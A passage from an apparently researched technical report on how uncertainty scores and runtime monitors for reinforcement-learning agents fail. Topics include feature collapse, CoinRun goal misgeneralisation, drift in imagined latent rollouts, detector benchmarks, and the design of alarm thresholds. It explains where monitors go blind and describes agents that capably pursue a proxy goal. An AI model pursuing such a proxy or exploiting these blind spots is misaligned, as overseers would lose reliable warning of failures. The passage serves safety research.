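A network turns a picture into features, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Training favours features that help with the task, so other information in the picture may be lost. A new input can then end up with the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives this as a reason why distances between features may fail to capture epistemic uncertainty. In the platform game, a feature for solid ground might respond to ice exactly as it does to stone, and any score computed from such features would be as low on ice as on stone. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes detection as impossible in principle once the features overlap. This is true of monitors that use only the features, but a monitor that receives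 the picture itself might still detect the ice.

Good performance by the agent does not rule out feature collapse. On a toy problem with two classes of points, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) found feature collapse in a network that had the same test accuracy as the networks it was compared with.

The usual remedy limits how much the network f can squeeze or stretch the distance d between any two inputs:

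K₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ × d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit K₁ keeps different inputs apart. Developers often try to enforce it by building layers of the form x + g(x) and limiting how fast g can change. If g changes by at most 0.9 for each unit of change in x, the sum must change by at least 0.1. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that this guarantee does not apply to the architectures researchers actually use, and that looser limits on g tend to work better in practice. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that limiting g reduced feature collapse, whereas training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. Keeping features the task does not need can also reduce accuracy.

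Even a perfect guarantee would preserve only the distance between the images, which is small if an important object covers few pixels.

### A wrong goal pursued competently

In the platform game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles such as saws and enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward.

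The definition can also be made into a calculation, which compares how probable a path is for an agent with some goal and for a policy with none. In a simple grid world, a path to the correct goal and a path to the goal's old position each had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path on which the agent got stuck had a probability of 0.07. Competent behaviour is therefore no evidence that the agent has the right goal.

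The value estimates in CoinRun did not reveal the failure either. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, even though the value network had learned to assign a high value to the wall.

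*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured a kind of uncertainty with the coin moved. The agent could ask for help by handing a step to a second agent that had trained on moved-coin levels. It asked when its action probabilities looked uncertain by one of five scores, such as their entropy or the probability of the most likely action. Each score's thresholds were percentiles of that score on the training levels. Over 1,000 test levels, the agent rarely asked for help at a coin in the middle of the level and asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training. Asking at random steps worked significantly better than using any of the five scores.

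Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal inputs look like. It barely beat the action scores when given the raw picture, possibly because the coin is so small. It did about as well as random requests when given the agent's internal features, and the team found no link between its requests and the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two further helpers directly on the moved-coin levels to test whether the necessary information was available. The helper that received the picture triggered a help request on 11.4 percent of steps with a coin present and on none without. The helper that received only the agent's features triggered one on 6.1 percent of steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, so no monitor built on them could detect that it had moved.

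None of the five action scores estimates epistemic uncertainty, since an agent can be undecided between two actions simply because they are equally good. No value-ensemble spread or RND score seems to have been published for these levels. An ensemble's spread would probably stay low if all its members had learned to value the wall, and RND, like Deep SVDD, would have to detect the small coin.

### Dangers that the agent has met often

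An agent can also take a risk that its training covered thoroughly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, where the coin is the only source of reward. A collision kills the agent and ends the level but carries no other penalty.

A level might have a 40-step shortcut past a saw that kills the agent 5 percent of the time, and a safe 60-step detour. If the coin is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 10 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 6.4, and the detour is worth 10 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 5.5. An agent that has learned both values correctly takes the shortcut. After thousands of attempts, its value networks agree closely, and the low epistemic uncertainty is accurate. More training would not change the choice, because the fault is in the reward. Developers who want a warning in this case need a different score, such as the predicted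 probability of death.

### Imagined futures that drift towards the familiar

Some agents plan or learn with a latent dynamics model, which predicts compact features of future scenes instead of images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement is reliable over long sequences of these predictions. They used two versions of the model behind the Dreamer agents: the Recurrent State Space Model (RSSM), which represents randomness with Gaussian distributions, and Cat-RSSM, which uses discrete categories. They trained each version five times on each of four simulated control tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run), with a million environment steps per run. For every run, they also trained five networks to predict the next latent state, and used the divergence between the five predictions as the measure of local, or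 single-step, uncertainty.

Berger and colleagues compared two kinds of 50-step sequence. In the first, the model received the real image before each prediction. In the second, it received no images after the start, and each prediction became the input to the next, as happens when Dreamer trains its policy in imagination. In each run, they started from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, with ten repetitions per state. They trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state, then measured error as the average absolute difference between the decoded position and the position obtained by replaying the same actions in the simulator.

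With real pictures, the predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts the error began high and fell as pictures came in. Without pictures, the error grew from both kinds of start, but the disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly dropped to the familiar level. The imagined sequences also systematically overestimated the reward, while sequences with pictures predicted it accurately.

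Berger and colleagues propose that this happens because of attractor behaviour, meaning that the model's imagined transitions tend to lead back to regions of latent space that the training data covered well. A robot might have fallen over while the model keeps imagining a smooth run. Each imagined step resembles thousands of steps in training, so the five networks agree about it, even though the sequence as a whole no longer matches the world. Disagreement measures whether the next step follows from the current latent state, but it cannot show that this state is wrong.

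The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the best run on each task, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. For contrast, they plotted an ensemble in the similar HalfCheetah task that reads the robot's joint positions and velocities directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty was high. Some of the drop in disagreement is also statistical, because states picked for their extreme disagreement will usually be followed by less extreme ones. This does not affect the result for familiar starts, where the error grew while the disagreement stayed low.

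*Biased Dreams* is direct evidence against trusting a low score that depends on long imagined sequences, for example when a safety filter approves a plan because its predicted steps all look certain. It is also a reason to worry about an agent whose pictures arrive late or stop, because the latent state then depends on the model's own predictions, and this fault is hard to detect. The paper is not evidence against a monitor that scores one step at a time from real pictures, which resembles the first kind of sequence, where errors did not build up.

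The result with real pictures is only partly reassuring, because the environments did not change during the tests and the pictures that corrected the model showed familiar bodies in familiar scenes. The experiment does not show whether the same model would represent ice as something new or as a kind of grass when ice first appeared. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent space, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve it.

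### States outside the agent's representation

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an aware domain, the set of states over which the agent's value functions are defined, from an unaware domain, the states whose existence and value are both unknown to the agent. When the agent reaches an unaware state, the method adds it to the aware domain and gives it the average value of the states already there, since nothing else is known about it.

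Their main theorem limits the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses over T episodes compared with the best possible policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. T appears only under square roots, so a hundred times as many episodes multiply the first and last terms by ten, and the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted has the same limit without the last term. Their proof relies on a "homeland condition", which requires that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one.

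This theorem is about learning, so it gives little assurance about a deployed agent. It allows bad visits to unknown states as long as they become rare, which is acceptable in a game that restarts after each episode but not in a car. It also assumes a finite number of states, so the agent can recognise a new one by looking it up in a list. A network that reads pixels has no such list and outputs a value for every picture. If five value networks in an ensemble all followed the averaging rule, each would give a new state the average of its own values for the known states. These averages would be nearly equal, so the ensemble's spread would be low even though the state's visit count would be zero.

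Other events never enter the agent's input. If the platform game contained a poisonous gas that the picture did not show, a corridor with gas and one without would be the same state to the agent, so introducing the gas would not add a state to any list.

### Replies to silent failure

The most direct remedy for shared errors is a more diverse ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds. On a summarization task with their largest ensemble members, summaries chosen by the more diverse ensemble beat those of the original language model 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for the less diverse ensemble and 85.3 percent for single reward models. But the lists and the long summaries came from training against the more diverse kind of ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several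 models as evaluators and had the same problem. Late in training, the evaluators' combined score kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

Developers can also add a term to the training loss that makes ensemble members differ more, one of the approaches described in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025). In CoinRun this would help if some members learned to assign value to the coin and others to the wall, because they would then disagree once the two were separated. Different random seeds are probably not enough, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across seeds. Greater diversity does not raise uncertainty about a familiar danger or an invisible gas.

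Randomized priors make ensemble members less likely to extrapolate alike, but the benefit depends on the input to the fixed networks. Fixed networks that receive the raw image can respond to ice even when the trained features do not, though a moved coin may change the image too little to produce much spread. If the fixed networks instead receive collapsed features, which are the same for ice and stone, their outputs are also the same for both.

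A second monitor that tracks prediction errors can catch some of these failures. In tests by Haider and colleagues, prediction errors revealed faults that the variance of the predictions missed. The monitor should react when the agent falls into a pit drawn as ground, or slides on ice that its features don't distinguish from stone. It has to compare predicted and observed images or positions, because an error measured between features that are the same for ice and stone could be zero. It will not react when an agent runs past a coin exactly as predicted. The reward prediction error might rise at the end of such a level, where the value estimate is high and no reward comes, but by then the agent has missed the coin.

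For goal misgeneralisation, changing the training levels works better than watching for uncertainty. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Both remedies require developers to realise in advance that the coin's position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces the need for this foresight by training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, which tend to separate the true goal from its substitutes. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) kept learning on moved-coin levels without receiving reward information. It got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent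 for a standard agent, so most of the problem remained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether developers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how they trained it, using more than 100 training procedures and more than 250 altered environments.

Separate checks on outcomes provide the measurement from outside the ensemble that Afrin and Shihab's algebra requires. A program that counts collected coins would reveal the CoinRun agent's failure within a few levels, even if its networks agree. But the check may be noisy. If the shared error has a variance of 4 and the check adds independent noise with a variance of 2, an audit will report a shared variance of 6. Afrin and Shihab remove the excess by adding a second check whose noise is independent of the first's, so that the covariance between the two sets of measured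 errors is 4. They recommend checks that work in different ways, since similar ones may make the same mistakes.

Outcome checks detect a 5 percent death rate only after several deaths, so they are better suited to simulators and tasks where failure does little harm than to cars. They also depend on someone choosing the right outcome to measure. For example, a check that only counts coins would not detect the gas.

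## Turning the score into an alarm

Developers usually choose a monitor's alarm threshold using clean episodes, in which nothing is wrong. They run the trained agent, record the score at every step, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the scores lies above it. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, for example, 5 percent of the recorded steps would have raised an alarm. These episodes must be separate from the monitor's training episodes, because a network's errors are usually smaller on its training data, which would make the threshold too low.

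This method needs no examples of faults, so it controls only the rate of false alarms. The share of faults the monitor detects depends on how much each fault raises the score.

### False alarms per hour

An agent that acts 10 times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per step gives 36 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 5 percent gives 1,800. If the steps were independent, a 500-step episode would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.1 percent rate (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). But neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so false alarms come in runs. As a result, fewer episodes contain a false alarm, and an operator would experience each run as a single alarm.

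For an agent that takes 10 steps a second, one false alarm an hour means that only 1 clean step in 36,000 can score above the threshold. Twenty episodes of 500 steps give developers only 10,000 scores, so the right threshold is probably higher than any score they have recorded, and they have to extrapolate to estimate it.

In the intersection study by Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, about 1 percent of the scores were above 0.15. At four decisions a second, a limit of 0.15 would have rejected the agent's choice about 144 times an hour in ordinary traffic. The limit they used, 0.2, avoids most of these rejections but also allows every action that scores between 0.15 and 0.2.

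### Rare accidents

When accidents are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 ends in an accident, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of these episodes and 5 percent of the safe ones. In 100,000 episodes, the counts are:

| Episodes | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an accident | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
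| All | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged episodes, or 1.8 percent, contain an accident. Detecting all 100 accidents would raise this share to 2.0 percent, while flagging 0.1 percent of the safe episodes instead of 5 percent would raise it to 47 percent. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares faulty with normal steps regardless of how common each is.

Whether 1.8 percent is good enough depends on the fallback. The monitor interrupts about 55 safe episodes for each accident it catches. That may be acceptable if the fallback slows a warehouse robot for a few seconds, but hard braking on a motorway can itself cause a crash. If braking caused a crash in more than 1.8 percent of the 4,995 safe episodes that the monitor flags, the monitor would cause more accidents than it prevented, even if braking averted all 90 of the real ones. Human supervisors may also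 stop responding after the first few dozen false alarms.

### Score drift

A single threshold for the whole episode works best if the score's usual level stays the same throughout, which it often does not. A model of a landing spacecraft may predict free flight well and touchdown badly, so its error rises towards the end of every landing. A monitor with a constant threshold then raises too many false alarms late in the episode and misses faults early on.

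Score drift can also make a useless detector look good. In many tests, researchers introduce a fault partway through an episode, label the earlier steps normal and the later ones faulty, and compute the AUROC. The invented scores below are for a monitor whose score rises during every episode. The fault begins at step 150.

| Step | Clean episode | Fault with no effect on the score | Fault that adds 0.5 |
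| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

In the third column, all three scores after step 150 are higher than the score before it, so the AUROC is 1 even though the monitor did not react to the fault.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) removes this effect with a matched-time comparison. It pairs each faulty episode with a clean twin that starts from the same random seed, and compares their scores over the same steps after the fault begins. In the example, the twin's scores are also 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2, so the AUROC is 0.5. For the fault that adds 0.5, the faulty score is higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The exception is the faulty 1.9 at step 200, which is lower than the clean 2.2 at step 400, because the AUROC compares every faulty score with every clean one,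 even across different steps. Drift can therefore still lower the AUROC when the score responds to a fault, although it can no longer make the score seem to detect a fault that it missed.

The twins are matched by time step, so they may be in different situations when they are compared. If the fault changes how the agent moves, the faulty lander may still be in the air at step 300 when its twin has already touched down. The comparison then includes the later consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself. This method also works only for evaluation, because a deployed agent has no clean twin.

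Mittag and colleagues measured the drift by applying the usual labels to clean episodes, as if a fault had begun a third of the way through. A detector that reacts only to faults should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. Five of their eight detectors, including ensemble disagreement, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar stretches of an episode move apart, had the highest, at 0.812. On episodes with real faults, its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared early with late steps and 0.539 when they compared matched steps, so nearly all of its apparent success was drift. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.376 on the clean episodes. Its score tends to fall over time, so the usual comparison would underrate it.

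Published results that rely on the usual comparison are therefore hard to interpret. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that uses only the average of the last ten readings and how closely the latest one resembles the rest. With light noise on CartPole, the detector had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.55 for an ensemble of dynamics models that needs much more computation. But *DEEDEE* labelled the steps before and after the fault within each episode, so some of the difference could come from drift. Its procedure builds on that of Haider and colleagues, whose results may also contain some drift.

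### One lander and nine faults

Mittag and colleagues tested their eight detectors on a single DQN policy that had learned to land reliably in LunarLander. They trained the detectors on 30 clean episodes of up to 500 steps, then used them to score 20 episodes for each of nine faults, with the fault starting at step 166. The delay in the table is the average number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. An episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps, the rest of the episode.

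| Detector | What raises its score | Mean AUROC, matched steps | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a recent window | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | A state that is rare in clean episodes | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 131.6 |
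| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the state | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average clean state | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches moving apart | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations that add up over time | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, is the prediction-error detector that Haider and colleagues developed.

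PEDM has the best AUROC, but its strict threshold gives it the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score that PEDM gave to any held-out clean step, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. As a result, faulty steps often scored higher than clean ones but still fell below the threshold. When the fault exaggerated every movement of the lander, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. At 10 steps a second, those delays are 29.7 and 2.7 seconds.

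The easiest faults changed the readings themselves. For random noise, readings that dropped to zero, and readings shuffled in time, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Two faults were much harder:

- A delay replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The best AUROC was 0.697. An old observation is a perfectly normal one, so a detector can notice the fault only by comparing it with the agent's recent actions or movements.
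- Another fault exaggerated the lander's movement only on steps when the policy fired the main engine. The best AUROC was 0.636, and PEDM, which achieved it, never raised an alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

These figures also depend on the severity chosen for each fault. When the severity of exaggerated movement rose from 0.1 to 0.8, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927. An average over nine faults therefore partly reflects those choices. The average also comes from one policy in one environment, and a policy that flies differently might suit other detectors.

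### Six environments and fifteen detectors

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) address both limits in a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten policies in each of six environments: LunarLander, the jointed arm Acrobot, three simulated walking robots and a simplified version of Breakout. They compared fifteen detectors, again at matched steps. Before running any detector, they chose five severity levels for each fault by measuring how much it altered the episodes. They excluded a fault from an environment if they could not produce five distinct levels or if a stronger setting had a weaker effect.

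Only four of the nine faults passed in all six environments: noise, dropped readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and an actuator that gets stuck. The main results are averages over these four:

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps above a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error of one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
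| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility) is the researchers' own detector. All the detectors in this table score higher than, or close to, the leading ones on LunarLander alone, but the faults here are easier to detect. The delay and the engine fault, which were the hardest on LunarLander, each failed to qualify in four of the six environments and dropped out of the main comparison. The rise in ensemble disagreement's score from 0.720 to 0.864 is therefore not evidence that the method has improved.

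Even with an AUROC of 0.958, a threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of faulty steps would raise an alarm on 12.8 percent of clean ones. At 10 steps a second, that is more than one false alarm a second. A monitor does not need to catch that many faulty steps, since one timely alarm per fault is enough. The thresholds actually used were the 95th percentile of scores from 20 clean episodes per policy, which should flag about 5 percent of clean steps. On new clean episodes, every detector but one flagged 4.7 to 5.1 percent.

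This low threshold also helps to explain the short delays. If a score were independent random noise at each step, it would cross the 95th percentile once every 20 steps on average, so it would seem to detect any fault within about 20 steps. Real scores change more slowly, and the weakest detectors have delays of more than 180 steps. Still, a delay of 11 or 12 steps would be more impressive at a threshold with a tolerable rate of false alarms.

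The researchers repeated the test for drift, and eight of the fifteen detectors falsely indicated a fault in the second part of clean episodes. These included PEDM and ACTI but not ensemble disagreement, although it had drifted on the single lander. A pilot study shows how much such effects can distort a conclusion. Giving the detector the agent's action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 when the study used one policy and compared early with late steps, but the gain was only 0.010 with ten policies and matched steps.

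### Why disagreement misses some faults

Ensemble disagreement can miss a heavier arm or a fault that exaggerates the arm's movements, because it is calculated without the state the arm actually reaches. If five models predict turns of 1.9 to 2.1 degrees and the arm turns 3.2, the spread of the predictions is the same as it would be without the fault, but their average is wrong by about 1.2 degrees.

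In the follow-up, ensemble disagreement scored an AUROC of 0.587 on this fault in Acrobot, little better than guessing, while PEDM scored 0.948. On LunarLander the figures were 0.536 and 0.790. In the main comparison, a single network's prediction error scored 0.911, almost as good as PEDM's 0.917. PEDM's advantage over disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from comparing predictions with the outcome, and little from using an ensemble.

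In Breakout, however, ensemble disagreement beat PEDM on the same kind of fault, 0.843 to 0.727. The researchers could not alter Breakout's physics as directly as the robots', so they applied the fault to the observations instead. This probably produced observations unlike any in the clean episodes, and the models' predictions could disagree on those before the next observation arrived.

### A simpler detector that works as well

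ACTI began as an idea from physics. It uses one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. Its raw score is the difference between two log probabilities:

log q(next state, given current state and action) − log q(current state, given next state and action)

Some steps, such as a foot hitting the ground, are hard to predict in either direction even when nothing is wrong. The two terms might be −2 and −1 on an easy step and −12 and −11 on a hard one, so the difference is −1 both times. The researchers hoped a fault would disturb one direction more than the other and so stand out from ordinary difficulty.

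To test this, they built ACTI-Forward, which drops the backward model and is otherwise the same. Its raw score is −log q(next state), the Shannon surprise of the outcome. The two versions' AUROCs differed by a statistically insignificant 0.002. ACTI-Forward raised its alarms 2.2 steps sooner on average and had a slightly but significantly better balance of precision and recall. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, which needs one model instead of two. They suggest that the backward model adds little because both models learn from the same transitions and because a later correction for each time step already removes much of the ordinary difficulty.

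That correction and a moving average account for most of ACTI's 0.041 lead over PEDM. At the middle level of severity, the moving average alone raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, and the correction added another 0.009. PEDM's score includes neither, so adding them might close much of the gap. Developers can add both to almost any score, including ensemble disagreement.

### Calibration for each time step

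The correction replaces a single usual level with one for each step of the episode. Developers record a set of clean episodes and compute the mean and standard deviation of the score at step 1, at step 2, and so on. At run time, the monitor computes

z = |score − usual score at this step| / standard deviation at this step

If the standard deviation in the invented drift example is 0.2 at every step, a score of 2.4 gives z = 1 at step 400, where 2.2 is usual, and z = 5 at step 200, where 1.4 is usual. Calibrating by time step made ACTI's alarms go off about 16 steps earlier than using one calibration for the whole episode.

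Taking the absolute value of the difference means that unusually low scores count too. In Breakout at the middle severity, ACTI's AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute value and close to 0.5 when only high scores, or only low scores, counted.

This kind of calibration has no formal guarantee, and it assumes that every episode follows roughly the same timetable, which is reasonable for a landing that always starts at the same height. In a platform game where the cave comes at step 200 in one level and step 300 in the next, the average for step 200 mixes caves with open ground. A delivery robot that runs all day has no natural starting point for counting steps. The estimates also need enough data. Mittag and colleagues used 20 episodes, and a standard deviation estimated from 20 values is typically off by about 16 percent, even when the values follow a normal distribution.

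### Smoothing

A moving average replaces the score with its mean over the last L steps. If the noise at each step is independent, averaging over 20 steps divides its standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, while a fault that lasts 20 steps raises the average as much as it raises the score. At the middle severity, smoothing over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but it also raised the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. At 10 steps per second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 4 metres during those 4 extra steps.

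The faults in both studies continued to the end of the episode, which favours smoothing. Smoothing shrinks short spikes. In the constructed trace of the platform game, the RND score rises from 1 to 4 for the four steps in which the agent falls into the pit, but the average over 20 steps reaches only 1.6. The three frames of pink ground, which score 9, bring the average to 2.2. An operator can run two alarms to get warnings of both slow faults and sudden mistakes, one on the raw score with a high threshold and one on the average with a lower threshold, but their false alarms add up.

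### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds up deviations instead of averaging them:

g = max(0, previous g + score − usual score − slack)

Suppose the usual score is 1, the slack is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when g reaches 5. A fault that raises the score to 2 adds 0.5 to g at every step and triggers the alarm after 10 steps. A score of 1.4 never adds anything because it exceeds the usual score by less than the slack. A single spike to 4 adds 2.5, which the next five ordinary steps remove. The method therefore suits small, lasting changes, and unlike a moving average it has no fixed window.

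CUSUM applies an older idea, the sequential probability ratio test. As Aljaafari and colleagues describe it, the test compares two hypotheses by updating the ratio of the data's likelihoods under each hypothesis after every new observation. It stops when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries, which the user derives from the error rates they will accept. The test requires knowing the distribution of the observations under each hypothesis. For CUSUM, if clean scores were independent and had a known, constant distribution, one could calculate the average time between false alarms for any threshold. A drifting score does not have a constant distribution, and g grows whenever the score's usual level rises above the reference value.

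CUSUM did badly in the tests. On the single lander, its AUROC was 0.495, and it was not the best detector even for a fault that grows slowly, which it seems suited to. In the six environments, its AUROC was 0.740, with an average delay of 182.5 steps. But these versions accumulated deviations in the agent's state, such as its position and speed, which change during any normal episode. The results are therefore weak evidence about a cumulative sum of prediction errors calibrated for each time step, where the clean score would stay closer to constant.

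### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods turn a set of clean scores into a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. For n clean scores and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 999 scores and α = 0.01, this is the 990th score. A new clean score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

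This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new scores would be just as probable in any other order. Scores from successive steps of an episode are not exchangeable, because a step on ice, for example, usually follows another step on ice. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that the assumption is generally inappropriate when each observation depends on the ones before it.

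Whole episodes are a better unit. If the developers run the same agent in independently generated levels and keep only the highest score from each clean episode, those maxima are exchangeable. A threshold computed from them limits the chance of any false alarm during a new clean episode. It also allows for drift, since each maximum includes the worst part of the episode, but the monitor remains insensitive at steps where the score is usually low. With 20 clean episodes, the lowest false-alarm rate the developers can guarantee is 1 in 21 episodes, or 4.8 percent. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1 percent takes 999 clean episodes.

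The guarantee no longer holds if the deployed agent encounters a different mix of levels or if the developers update its policy. It also covers only false alarms. Aljaafari and colleagues describe a detector that combines conformal thresholds with learned models of the agent's transitions, and they warn that it is sensitive to errors in those models. A poor model also makes larger errors on the clean episodes, which raises the threshold. The false-alarm rate still holds, but the monitor misses more faults.

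### Anytime-valid tests

A monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate per episode keeps raising false alarms for as long as the agent runs. Kurečka and colleagues study monitors with a stronger guarantee, called anytime validity, which means that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the run.

Their monitors work like a gambler who bets against the model of the environment. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Each possible next state pays out some multiple of the stake, and the average payout must be at most 1 if the model is right. Because the gambler then cannot expect to profit, the probability of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises its alarm at that level, which is 20 times the starting wealth for α = 0.05.

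The model can leave some room for error. In one example from the paper, an agent moves along a line of cells, and the model puts the chance that a step to the right succeeds somewhere between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet pays 1.1 if the step succeeds and 0.4 if the agent slips. Its average payout is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. Now a wind blows to the right and raises the chance of success to 0.95. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

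0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step. It reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, after some 67 steps. A bolder bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip has a higher average payout in the wind, about 1.12, but it loses everything at the first slip.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of fair bets, so the choice of bets affects only how soon the alarm comes. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to move left 90 percent of the time. A gambler who knew about the wind would need about 130 steps on average to raise the alarm. A monitor that learned a separate bet for every cell and action needed about 2,100, because it had to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. A monitor that used the cell's position to share what it learned across cells needed about 350.

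Some monitors base their bets only on the probability the model assigned to each outcome, ignoring which outcome it was. These monitors can miss some changes in the environment, and so can surprise scores. Suppose the model gives every intended step a 0.75 chance of success, but in the wind, steps to the right succeed 95 percent of the time and steps to the left 55 percent. If the agent goes left and right equally often, 75 percent of its steps succeed overall, as the model predicted. The average Shannon surprise is also the same as without the wind, so a monitor that tracks only this average cannot detect the change however long it runs.

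Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 test cases on simple simulated systems with a finite number of states. In the 148 cases where the model was right, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the promised limit of 5 percent. In the rest, their method missed 5.0 percent of the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. Two earlier kinds of monitor missed 15.8 and 21.5 percent of these runs.

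The guarantee depends on the true environment lying within the range the model allows. If a learned model is slightly wrong but treated as exact, it may eventually trigger an alarm in a healthy system. Widening the range prevents this but also hides any change small enough to fit inside it. The range is easy to define for a grid with known cells but much harder to justify for a neural network that predicts pictures. Kurečka and colleagues leave learned world models such as Dreamer's to future work.

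A long healthy period can also delay the alarm. If the gambler in the first example had placed the same bet while steps succeeded 75 percent of the time, the wealth would have shrunk by about 15 percent per step and fallen to 0.001 after 44 steps. Once the wind started, the wealth would have to grow 20,000-fold instead of 20-fold to raise the alarm, which would take about 220 steps instead of 67. A monitor that learns to bet cautiously while the model fits loses much less. A cumulative sum avoids the problem because it never falls below zero, but its chance of a false alarm keeps growing as long as the agent runs.

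## Whether uncertainty predicts accidents in time to act

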